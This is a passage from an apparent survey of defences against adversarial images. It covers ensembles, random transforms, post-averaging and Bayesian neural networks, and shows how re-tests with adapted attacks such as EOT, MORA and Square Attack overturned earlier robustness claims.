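Mixup Inference blends 60% of the input with 40% of another picture, repeats this with 15 different pictures and averages the logits. To test it, its designers computed several finished perturbations and averaged them. When Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The underlying network, which had its own form of adversarial training, was 42.5% accurate under attack without any blending, so the averaging added little or no robustness.

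### Adding more members

All four methods for training diverse members fared badly when Yu and colleagues tested them with MORA, the attack that reweights the members at every step. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at a budget of 0.01, before and after MORA, for ensembles that average probabilities. The figures before MORA were either reported by the methods' designers or reproduced by Yu and colleagues. The figure before MORA for three-member ADP is well below the 48.4% in its designers' paper.

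| Training method | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 29.1 → 0.3 | 25.1 → 0.7 | 20.2 → 1.3 |
| GAL | 19.5 → 0.5 | 41.4 → 16.1 | 56.3 → 27.4 |
| DVERGE | 47.4 → 25.3 | 55.7 → 39.5 | 59.6 → 55.6 |
| TRS | 19.7 → 7.6 | 23.2 → 12.5 | 23.6 → 15.6 |

All the ensembles except ADP became clearly more robust as they grew, even under the strongest attack. DVERGE's robustness rose 30 points between three and eight members, with almost no change in clean accuracy. This is what we would expect if averaging dissimilar members removes some adversarial images. The results for TRS may understate its robustness, because Yu and colleagues had to train the networks themselves and reached only 69% to 73% clean accuracy.

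The gains are limited to small perturbations. A budget of 0.01 is only a third of the usual limit. Yu and colleagues report that most of these ensembles have zero or near-zero accuracy once the budget reaches 0.02.

MORA also undermines a common argument for diversity, that an attacker must fool most of the members. It could defeat eight-member ensembles that averaged probabilities even when five members were still right. Suppose three members are almost certain of the same wrong class and the other five give the correct class a probability of 0.55. The average probability is then at least 0.37 for the wrong class and about 0.34 for the correct one. Whenever the defender averages probabilities, a few confident members can outweigh a less confident majority in this way.

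Reweighting accounts for much of MORA's strength. In tests on GAL and DVERGE, a version without reweighting improved faster at first but made little progress after about ten steps. On the eight-member GAL ensemble, full MORA was stronger after 31 steps than every competing single-loss attack was after 500. Even AutoAttack left this ensemble with 37.5% accuracy, ten points higher than under MORA.

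### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described adversarial training as empirically robust, although it lowers accuracy on clean images and does not protect against kinds of perturbation not used in training. An ensemble might do better if its members were already somewhat robust.

Pang and colleagues added ADP to adversarially trained ensembles. At a perturbation budget of 0.02, accuracy under PGD rose from 32.8% to 36.2%. They ran PGD with the same ten short steps that had led to a 48-point overestimate of ADP's accuracy under attack, so the 3.4-point gain is weak evidence that ADP helps.

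Yu and colleagues tested a combination of DVERGE and adversarial training more thoroughly. The table shows the results at a budget of 0.03, close to the standard 8/255, for ensembles that average their networks' probabilities.

| Members | Clean accuracy | Accuracy before MORA | Accuracy under MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.78% | 45.09% | 42.65% |
| 5 | 86.09% | 42.57% | 40.75% |
| 8 | 86.69% | 40.80% | 39.35% |

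MORA lowered these figures by no more than 2.5 points, and AutoAttack's results were within 0.1 points of MORA's. Attacks this different would be unlikely to agree so closely if the gradients were badly masked. The result depended on how the defender combined the members' predictions. When the members voted, the three-member ensemble appeared to be 59.13% accurate, but MORA reduced its accuracy to 38.24%.

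Larger ensembles were now less robust, the reverse of the pattern for DVERGE alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles can be harmful. But clean accuracy rose by almost as much as robust accuracy fell, so the result may reflect a different trade-off between the two. The DVERGE loss has one term for every other member, so if the designers added the two losses without rescaling them, adversarial training would have less relative weight as the ensemble grew. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing ensembles of different sizes whose members were all trained the same way.

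Another two-network defence, by Rafael Pinot and colleagues, did worse than a single adversarially trained network. Its second member trains on adversarial images made against the first. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) found that the designers' attack combined the members' logits, although the defence combines their probabilities. Accuracy fell from 60.72% to 37.37% when the attack used probabilities instead. A single adversarially trained network of the same design reached 45.08% under 20 steps of PGD. Attacking only the first member had already reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 54.60%, lower than under the designers' attack on both members, a sign that their attack was faulty.

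Later work has tried to reduce the computation that diverse ensembles need. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes methods that save training time by using faster but weaker attacks to create the training images, which carries the same risk as one-step training. *Two is Better than One* (2025) trained compact ensembles with several diversity terms and found that they performed similarly. With ResNet-18 members, the versions based on ADP, GAL and DVERGE had clean accuracies of 84.9% to 86.1% and differed by at most two percentage points on every other accuracy measure.

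## Does averaging over altered copies of the image stop the attacks?

Averaging over altered copies of the image requires only one network and, in its simplest form, no extra training. A perturbation tuned to exact pixel values often stops working after a small shift or a little noise. But every copy passes through the same weights, so the predictions have even more in common than those of separately trained networks. The best-known defences of this kind looked strong mainly because their designers tested them with attacks that ignored the averaging or followed poor gradients.

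### The Fourier argument for post-averaging

*Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to average over copies. Many networks are piecewise linear, and a layer of 1,000 units with 200 inputs can divide the input space into more than 10²⁰⁰ linear regions. Most of these regions contain no training picture, so training does not control the network's slope there. Each region is so small that an ordinary picture rarely lands in a badly behaved one, but there are so many that one lies close to almost any picture, and an attacker can search for it.

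Fourier analysis describes a function as a sum of waves, and a function that changes sharply across tiny regions must include high-frequency waves. Lin and colleagues derive the Fourier transform of a fully connected network and show that its high-frequency part decays without reaching zero. They attribute adversarial images to the high-frequency part that remains.

Their remedy, post-averaging, replaces the network's output f(x) with its average over a ball C of radius r and volume V around the picture:

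f_C(x) = (1/V) ∫_C f(x − x′) dx′

The effect is easiest to see in one dimension. Averaging the wave sin(ωx) over the interval from x − r to x + r gives the same wave multiplied by

sin(rω) / (rω)

With r = 1, a slow wave with ω = 0.5 keeps 96% of its height, while a fast wave with ω = 10 keeps about 5%. In n dimensions, the height of fast waves falls in proportion to (r|ω|)^(−(n+1)/2).

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of realistic size, so Lin and colleagues estimate it. They take six points along each of 60 random directions, at distances of ±r/3, ±2r/3 and ±r from the image. With the image itself, this makes 60 × 6 + 1 = 361 evaluations per prediction. A second version uses directions that lead straight towards nearby region boundaries.

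The table shows the accuracy of VGG16, an ImageNet network with ordinary training, on 5,000 pictures. The perturbation limit was 8/255 and the radius was 30.

| Attack | No defence | Post-averaging, random directions | Post-averaging, boundary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 71.9% | 67.9% |
| FGSM | 2.2% | 69.6% | 63.9% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| DeepFool | 1.2% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
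| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1% | 70.6% | 66.0% |

The number of copies hardly mattered. With six random directions instead of 60, accuracy on the FGSM images was still 69.4%. The radius mattered more, and reducing it to 4 lowered accuracy to 48.9%.

### Which network the attacks targeted

An accuracy of 70% would be unusually high for a defence that needs no training, since the adversarially trained ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged 46.7% at half this budget.

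The evaluation set-up explains the difference. Lin and colleagues ran each attack on the pre-trained VGG16 "without any modification", using pictures it labelled correctly, and kept the adversarial images from successful attacks. They then added post-averaging and counted how many of these images the network labelled correctly. No attack used the gradient of the averaged output, so the experiment measured how well perturbations transfer from the undefended network to the defended one. This test is especially easy to pass with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, because these attacks leave the image just across VGG16's decision boundary.

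Another experiment in the same paper already showed a weakness in post-averaging. Lin and colleagues again attacked the undefended network, making images that pushed the correct class out of VGG16's top five guesses. In the PGD test, post-averaging returned the correct class to the top five for 90.1% of the images, but to first place for only 31.7%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the complete defence with Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's scores. They took the settings from the designers' code, with 15 directions and a radius of 6 for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet. The budget was again 8/255.

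| Test set | Accuracy suggested by PGD | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 15.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.4% |

The ImageNet classifier was 77.3% accurate on clean pictures, so PGD had appeared to lower its accuracy by only about one point. Post-averaging draws new directions for each prediction, and Square Attack stops at the first wrong label, so some of the attack's successes may have been due to chance. But chance can change the label only when two classes have almost equal average scores, and Square Attack first had to alter the picture enough to make them so.

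### What is left of the Fourier argument

The re-test refutes the claim that high frequencies are the main reason networks are vulnerable. If they were, the averaged classifier would have had few adversarial images within the budget, but Square Attack found one for nearly every ImageNet picture. The mathematical result that averaging over a ball damps high frequencies still holds.

Averaging smooths out small fluctuations in a score but keeps its overall slope, so post-averaging does not weaken FGSM's attack on the linear cat detector. Post-averaging takes its points in opposite pairs, x + λv and x − λv, and a linear classifier's scores at the two points average to exactly its score at x. FGSM therefore lowers the detector's score by 0.96 with or without post-averaging.

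The distances involved support the same conclusion. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a random step is spread over all of them. If the radius of 30 is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the pixels, a random step of that length typically moves the picture by only 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.08 along any direction fixed in advance. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves it by 12.2 along the attack's direction. Post-averaging therefore flattens ripples in the logits along that direction if their wavelength is about 0.1 or less, but it barely affects a change that builds up over 12 units.

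Untrained regions also do not easily explain why perturbations transfer between networks. If the slopes in these regions were arbitrary, they would differ between networks, and perturbations that depended on them would rarely transfer. Wu and colleagues got better transfer from averaged gradients, which suggests that averaging keeps a weakness that many networks share.

A narrower version of the argument remains plausible. Some adversarial images depend on fine detail, and averaging can restore the correct label for those, which would explain the high accuracy in the transfer test. But an attacker who targets the average can look for adversarial images that don't depend on fine detail.

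### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) alters the picture's size and position instead of adding noise. The defence enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel picture to a random side length s from 299 to 330, then places it at a random position on a 331 by 331 black square. Each size allows (332 − s)² positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position in total. The basic version classifies one randomly chosen combination, while a version for a 2017 competition averaged the predictions for 30.

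Xie and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who knew different amounts about it. The table gives the defended Inception v3's accuracy on pictures that the undefended network had labelled correctly. FGSM could change each pixel value by at most 10/255 of the full range.

| Attack | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker uses one fixed pattern | Attacker uses 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
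| FGSM | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Attacking 21 patterns at once was much more effective than attacking one, so Xie and colleagues should have tested more. They dismissed an attack on all 12,528 as "computationally impossible". But the attacker needs only a good estimate of the average gradient. The error of that estimate depends on the number of patterns sampled and how much their gradients differ, not on the total number of patterns.

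EOT, which makes such an estimate at each step, reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues achieved this with a budget of about 8/255, smaller than the one used to obtain the 32.8% figure. Their task was also harder, because they had to make the classifier assign each image a randomly chosen target label. The same method also defeated random cropping and rescaling.

In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues enlarged the black square by one pixel, which allowed four positions for the image, and ran the attack on three of them. In the fourth position, Inception v3 still labelled 70.2% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly. They took this as evidence that padding works, but it is better evidence that the attack had overfitted to three positions, because moving a picture by one pixel hardly changes what the network responds to.

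The competition entry, which added the random patterns to an adversarially trained network, came second of 107. It scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the evaluation did not include an attacker with full knowledge of the transformations.

### A barrage of random transforms

In 2019, Edward Raff and colleagues responded to EOT with a defence that uses far more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies several alterations in random order and with random strength. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists the types of alteration, including JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming and colour changes.

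Applying k of n alterations to each copy allows n!/(n − k)! possible sequences, or about 17 million for five out of 30. As with padding, this number does not limit EOT, although *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that it makes preparation very hard for an attacker. The obstacles to EOT are that the gradient varies greatly between draws and that some alterations have no useful gradient.

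BaRT's designers combined EOT with BPDA, which substitutes a usable gradient for a missing one. For most alterations, they trained a small network to imitate the alteration and used its gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and found that the imitations were poor. Each pixel of the network's output depended only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, so the network could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. The table shows the rebuilt defence's accuracy on Imagenette under 40 steps of PGD with EOT, at a budget of 16/255.

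| Gradient used for the alterations | All 26 alterations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks for most | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Slope of 1, as if nothing had changed | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Even pretending that the alterations did nothing worked better than the trained imitations.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version of the defence they could, using only differentiable alterations and an optimisation program to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. Ordinary EOT left it 70.8% accurate on Imagenette, but their best attack reduced its accuracy to 6.3%. That attack used the margin of the average logits as its loss, gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combined several momentum terms with different decay factors. Without momentum,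 the attack reduced accuracy only to 51%.

The table compares the tuned defence with other networks in the same study. The budget was 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Random transforms | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
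| Random transforms with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training alone | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |

The CIFAR-10 result is the best evidence for random transforms. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* cites a similar figure, 29% under a customised attack, and counts BaRT among the few defences that have kept some robustness. Some of that robustness may be real, since strong alterations can wipe out small perturbations in a 32×32-pixel image. But the defence lowers clean accuracy by 14 points, while adversarial training alone gives more robustness and lowers clean accuracy slightly less. Adding random transforms to adversarial training made the network less robust on both test sets, perhaps because the 50-step attack used in training was too weak against a randomised network.

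### Retrying the same image

Random draws also give the attacker an option that a fixed classifier does not, which is to submit the same image again. If a perturbation works on a share q of the draws, the chance that it works at least once in N independent tries is

1 − (1 − q)^N

A perturbation that works on 20% of draws succeeds at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker needs only the predicted label, not gradients or scores.

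Averaging more copies makes each prediction steadier, which slows this attacker. Suppose there are two classes, each noisy copy of an image gets the wrong label with probability 0.4, and the classifier takes the majority of 100 copies. Each prediction is then wrong 1.7% of the time, but an attacker who tries 100 times still has an 82% chance of getting at least one wrong prediction.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier that takes a vote over copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and split the results into groups, treating each group as one prediction. For comparison, they built a version that always reuses the same noise. As the number of tries grew, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with 100 copies per prediction.

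If the noise is fixed, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an identical image but can still try slightly different ones. An attacker who knows the noise can also optimise against it. Lucas and colleagues compared fixed and randomised versions under PGD and found them about equally accurate once each prediction used at least five copies. Any robustness to PGD therefore came from averaging, with no visible contribution from unpredictability. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded, after re-examining thirteen defences, that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason for using it.

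The evidence is less clear for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Under attack, DiffPure was 67% accurate with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with new noise each time. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from the noise removal. But an attacker could average the gradients for two known patterns, so alternating between them should add little protection. The 16-point rise probably means that the attack handled the alternation poorly, in which case the 88% overestimates DiffPure's robustness.

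Researchers also disagree about when an attack on a randomised classifier has succeeded. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should judge the classifier's expected output over all random draws, and that the attacker must average enough draws to approximate it before declaring success. This test suits the question of whether averaging removes adversarial images, but a classifier in use makes each prediction from a limited number of draws.

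The way successful attacks are counted can change the measured accuracy by several points. Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack with EOT on their tuned Imagenette defence. Its accuracy was 85.5% when they tested the finished images on new random draws, but 77.3% when they counted any wrong label during the attack as a success. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier in all ten draws, which favours the defender. An image that works on 80% of draws would do this only 11% of the time, yet the accuracy of random resizing and padding still fell to 0.0%.

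## Does averaging over a Bayesian posterior stop the attacks?

Many sets of weights can fit the same training pictures. Ordinary training produces one, while a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many. Carbone and colleagues argued mathematically that this average leaves an attacker no gradient to follow, and their tests on MNIST appeared to confirm it. Feng and colleagues later traced the apparent robustness to errors in the attack code.

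### How a Bayesian network makes a prediction

The designer starts with a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing any data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct labels in the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

To classify a picture x, the program draws n sets of weights from the posterior and averages their probabilities:

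p(y | x) ≈ (1/n) Σ_k p(y | x, w_k)

The classifier is therefore an ensemble whose members all come from one distribution. Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by simulating a particle that moves through the space of weights. Its samples match the posterior more closely with more computing time, but it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference takes less computation because it fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, such as a separate normal distribution for each weight.

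### The vanishing-gradient theorem

The theorem concerns the data manifold, the set of all pictures that the data source can produce. MNIST pictures have 784 pixel values, but the pictures that look like digits form a surface with far fewer dimensions. The argument has three steps:

1. **Zero loss on the manifold.** With unlimited data and an unlimited number of units, training brings the loss to zero on every picture on the manifold. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so any gradient that remains must be at right angles to it.
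2. **Opposite pairs.** Training never tests the network away from the manifold, so the slope in those directions can take any value. For every network with gradient v at a picture, there is another with the same outputs on the manifold and gradient −v.
3. **Equal weight.** Both networks fit the data equally well. If the prior is uninformative, meaning that it favours neither, the posterior gives them equal weight and their gradients cancel. The average gradient is zero.

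Suppose each picture has two pixel values, a and b, and b is 0 in every real picture. A network whose lead for the correct class is a + 5b fits the data as well as one whose lead is a − 5b. A small change to b can fool either network, but the average of the two leads is a, which does not depend on b.

Other work supports this account of where the gradients point. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that training on data from a flat subspace can leave a large gradient perpendicular to it, and that this gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) reports that these gradients barely change from their random initial values during training. Networks with different initial weights should then have unrelated gradients off the manifold, so an ordinary ensemble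 would get some of the same cancellation. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) found that adversarial perturbations of real images were roughly perpendicular to an approximation of the manifold.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, unlimited network width, the exact posterior and an uninformative prior. Carbone and colleagues expected partial protection when these conditions are not met, but had no rigorous way to tell how close a real network comes to meeting them.

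The proof also has two gaps. First, cross-entropy is never negative, so an image with zero loss is at a minimum, where the loss gradient is zero in every direction. This is true for each network separately, so averaging has nothing to cancel. The argument makes more sense for the logits, which can have steep slopes off the manifold even when the loss is zero. The second gap is in the third step. Every network has a partner with the opposite gradient, but more sets of weights might produce v than −v. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and prove it for a special case.

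### The first tests

Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images with a budget of 0.1, using 250 draws from the posterior to compute each gradient. For comparison, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1. The table shows the accuracy under each attack.

| Test set and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
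| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They took the weakness of FGSM and PGD as support for the theorem. But random signs use no information about the network, so a working gradient attack with the same budget should beat them easily. The HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST was at most 85.0%, and PGD failed to find adversarial images for at least 12% of the pictures. A gradient attack that does worse than random signs is a standard warning sign of masked gradients. A gradient of exactly zero would produce the same result, because FGSM would then return the picture unchanged.

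Carbone and colleagues also trained more than a thousand networks and found that, with HMC, the more accurate ones changed their predictions less under FGSM. Masking could explain this too, since a more confident network tends to have smaller gradients.

### Three errors in the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code and found three errors:

- **Softmax applied twice.** A Bayesian network outputs averaged probabilities, but standard attack software expects logits and applies softmax itself. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23. The loss can then range only from 1.46 to 2.46, and it is nearly flat whenever the network is confident, even if the network is wrong.
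- **Numerical overflow.** The logits were so large that the gradient became zero for many pictures, as on the ballot networks. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 during the attack and tested the resulting images on the original network.
- **Averaged gradients.** The code averaged the gradients of the members' separate losses instead of computing the gradient of the average prediction's loss, so members that were already wrong had too much influence.

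After these corrections, the HMC network was 95.9% accurate on clean MNIST images, 11.6% under FGSM and 2.2% under 40 steps of PGD. The network trained with variational inference was 51.5% accurate under FGSM but only 0.07% under PGD.

Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and Carbone and colleagues used 0.1, so the larger budget must account for some of the drop from the earlier figures. Results on Fashion-MNIST give a better measure of the errors' effect. Feng and colleagues found two of the errors, the double softmax and the averaged gradients, in the code of another Bayesian defence. At a budget of 0.1, an HMC network had a robust accuracy of 40% when tested with that code, but about 6% under a correct attack.

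### Comparison with ordinary networks

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks on CIFAR-10, comparing an ordinary ResNet-18 with three Bayesian versions under attacks with a budget of 8/255. One version used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at each prediction and treats the results as draws from a posterior. Another used function-space variational inference, which fits the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attacks used ten draws from the posterior per step, and each final prediction averaged 100 draws.

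| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference on weights | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

Two of the Bayesian networks look much more robust under FGSM, but the advantage disappears under PGD. Averaging made a single gradient less useful for finding adversarial images but did not remove those images.

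Even the remaining 4% to 5% accuracy may come from the attack correcting some of the network's mistakes rather than from robustness. An attack that pushes every picture away from the label the network predicts would move some misclassified pictures to their correct labels. Each network misclassifies 5% to 7% of clean pictures, so this would leave about as much accuracy as was measured. Feng and colleagues use the predicted label in at least one of their attacks.

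HMC was impractical for a ResNet-18, so it was tested on a network with about 100,000 weights. Under PGD, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 0.6% on MNIST and 6.7% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.1% and 8.0% for an ordinary network of the same design. The Bayesian networks had no marked advantage at smaller attack budgets either. Whether an accurate posterior would help a large network is still unknown.

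### Why a zero gradient does not rule out adversarial images

Feng and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct in the infinite limit, but they dispute the experiments. A classifier can satisfy the theorem and still have adversarial images nearby. A single ordinary network trained to zero loss would also have a zero loss gradient at each picture, but its logits could still change quickly in some direction.

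The proof by Bortolussi and colleagues makes clear how much the averaged logits can change. An infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent normal priors becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average score after training has the form

score(x) = Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i)

The x_i are the training pictures, the c_i are constants fixed by training, and the kernel K determines how much each training picture influences the score at x. Bortolussi and colleagues assume that the manifold is a flat subspace through the origin of pixel space. If x is on the manifold and v is a unit vector perpendicular to the manifold, then v·x = 0 and v·x_i = 0 for every training picture.

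For a wide, fully connected network, K depends only on the dot products x·x, x·x_i and x_i·x_i. When an attacker moves from x to x + hv, at right angles to the manifold, x·x_i stays the same and x·x grows by h². The score therefore depends on h only through h², which has zero slope at h = 0, so the average gradient in that direction is zero.

The score can still change when h, the L2 length of the perturbation, is larger. Suppose the average lead on an MNIST picture is 1 − 0.2h². Its slope is zero at the picture itself, but the label becomes wrong once h exceeds 2.24. Changing all 784 pixel values by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 2.8, so an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.1 could move far enough.

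Averaging removes these adversarial images for some of the kernels the proof covers. If K depends only on x·x_i, the average score stays the same however far the attacker moves the image at right angles to the manifold. If K is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2s²), moving the image a distance h in that direction multiplies the score by exp(−h²/2s²), which shrinks the score but never changes its sign. With two classes, the label then changes only if the attacker also moves the image along the manifold. An infinitely wide neural network has no such guarantee, because its kernel also depends on x·x.

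Real pictures also violate the assumption of a flat manifold. If pictures of handwritten digits formed a flat subspace, the average of any two would also be a digit, but it usually isn't. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on a curved manifold, because for many kernels only nearby training pictures have much influence.

Their plots of a two-dimensional example show that the average gradient is zero on the manifold but not off it. PGD with a random start begins off the manifold, so it has a gradient to follow.

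A real classifier also averages a finite number of draws. If the draws' gradients are unrelated and equally long, the average of 250 is about 6% as long as a single gradient. If the classifier always uses the same 250 draws, this average is its true gradient. FGSM is unaffected by the gradient's small size, as Carbone and colleagues acknowledged, because it uses only the sign of each component.

### The later experiments

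Bortolussi and colleagues first tested the cancellation on a problem with two inputs, where they knew the manifold exactly. With 512 hidden units, the average slope perpendicular to the manifold was 0.123 for ordinary training and 0.013 to 0.048 for HMC, depending on the noise level assumed for the data. The cancellation is measurable in a finite network, but incomplete.

They also ran new attacks on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, using networks with one hidden layer and 50 draws per gradient.

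| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

The HMC network is 53 points more accurate than the ordinary one under PGD, and PGD is now slightly stronger than FGSM, as expected. But the paper still computes FGSM from the average of the members' separate loss gradients, and Feng and colleagues found the same coding errors behind both papers' robustness claims. The PGD attack also takes only fifteen steps from a single starting point, which makes it a weak test. The table is therefore weak evidence that HMC provides robustness at this budget, though the re-test at 0.3 does not rule out that it does.

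Bortolussi and colleagues tried to rule out masking by using ZOO, an attack that doesn't need the network's gradient. The Bayesian networks again did better than ordinary ones. However, ZOO estimates the gradient by making small changes to the picture and comparing the losses, so it fails in many of the same cases as a gradient attack. If the output is flat around the picture, the losses are the same and the estimated gradient is zero. A random search with large steps, such as Square Attack, would have been a better check.

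### How to test a Bayesian classifier

Feng and colleagues turned the errors they found into seven recommendations:

1. Attack the loss of the average prediction, at least if the loss is convex.
2. Make sure that the attack software does not apply a second softmax.
3. Fix the normalisation layers, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
4. Monitor the gradient throughout the attack, since it should never vanish.
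5. Increase the budget to see whether the classifier breaks, and check for obfuscated gradients. If it still looks robust, attack a network with fixed weights drawn from the posterior.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
7. Adapt the attack to everything the classifier relies on, including its estimates of uncertainty.

The third recommendation comes from a 2018 study by Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal, who reported that a Bayesian network's uncertainty could be used to detect adversarial images. The network's normalisation layers were still in training mode, so each output depended on the other images in its batch. Smith and Gal also processed clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, which may have helped the detector tell them apart. When Feng and colleagues fixed this and other errors, detection was no better than chance.

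A 2021 defence by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues illustrates the first recommendation. The original test computed each gradient from one randomly chosen network instead of the average, and it used a step size thousands of times larger than the full range of a pixel value. Correcting both problems lowered accuracy under PGD on MNIST from 11.4% to 4.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.16.

### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

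A Bayesian classifier can refuse to label a picture when its average prediction is too uncertain. This could protect it even if its labels are easy to change, provided that its predictions on adversarial images are uncertain. Feng and colleagues tested this with a two-stage attack called PGD+. The attack uses its first 40 steps to try to cause a wrong label and the next 40 to lower the uncertainty while staying within the perturbation budget.

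They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, let the classifier reject the ones it was most uncertain about, and averaged its accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier labels every clean picture correctly and every attacked one wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian networks scored about 20%, so they mostly rejected the clean pictures and kept the attacked ones. The uncertainty was of some use only for HMC on MNIST, which scored 60.2%, a little better than chance. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored only 41.3%.

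Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, side with Feng and colleagues that Bayesian averaging does not guarantee robustness. Their attacks can target any average that the network computes. To move an average μ(x) towards a chosen value G, an attacker follows the gradient of the squared distance between them:

2 (μ(x) − G) ∇μ(x)

The attacker has to estimate both factors from random draws. Using the same draws for both would bias the product, so Arce and colleagues draw a separate set for each.

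They used this method to make a small MNIST network uncertain about real digits and confident about pictures of letters, which it should have rejected. An L2 budget of 0.5 was enough to make the network's uncertainty nearly useless for telling the two apart. Raising uncertainty was easier than lowering it. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so the result shows that the attack works but is little evidence of how larger networks would respond.

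### Adding adversarial training

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) compares Bayesian networks trained with and without adversarial images. All of them average over a posterior from variational inference. The table gives their MNIST accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 2.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
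| Clean pictures only | 96% | 6% |
| Half clean, half one-step adversarial images | 87% | 14% |
| The same, with random noise added to the adversarial images | 96% | 67% |
| Several kinds of attack with random settings | 97% | 70% |

The first row is further evidence against built-in robustness, and its budget is smaller than the 2.8 that an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows. Every network in the table averages over a posterior, so the differences between them must come from the training.

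Arce and colleagues credit the gain in the third row to modelling the attacker as random, but there may be a simpler explanation. One-step adversarial training often fails in ordinary networks too, and adding noise to the training images is a known remedy, so the same change might have helped without averaging over weights. Testing this would require training ordinary networks on the same noisy adversarial images and using a stronger attack than PGD alone.

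## Why did ensembles that withstood AutoAttack fail against adapted attacks?

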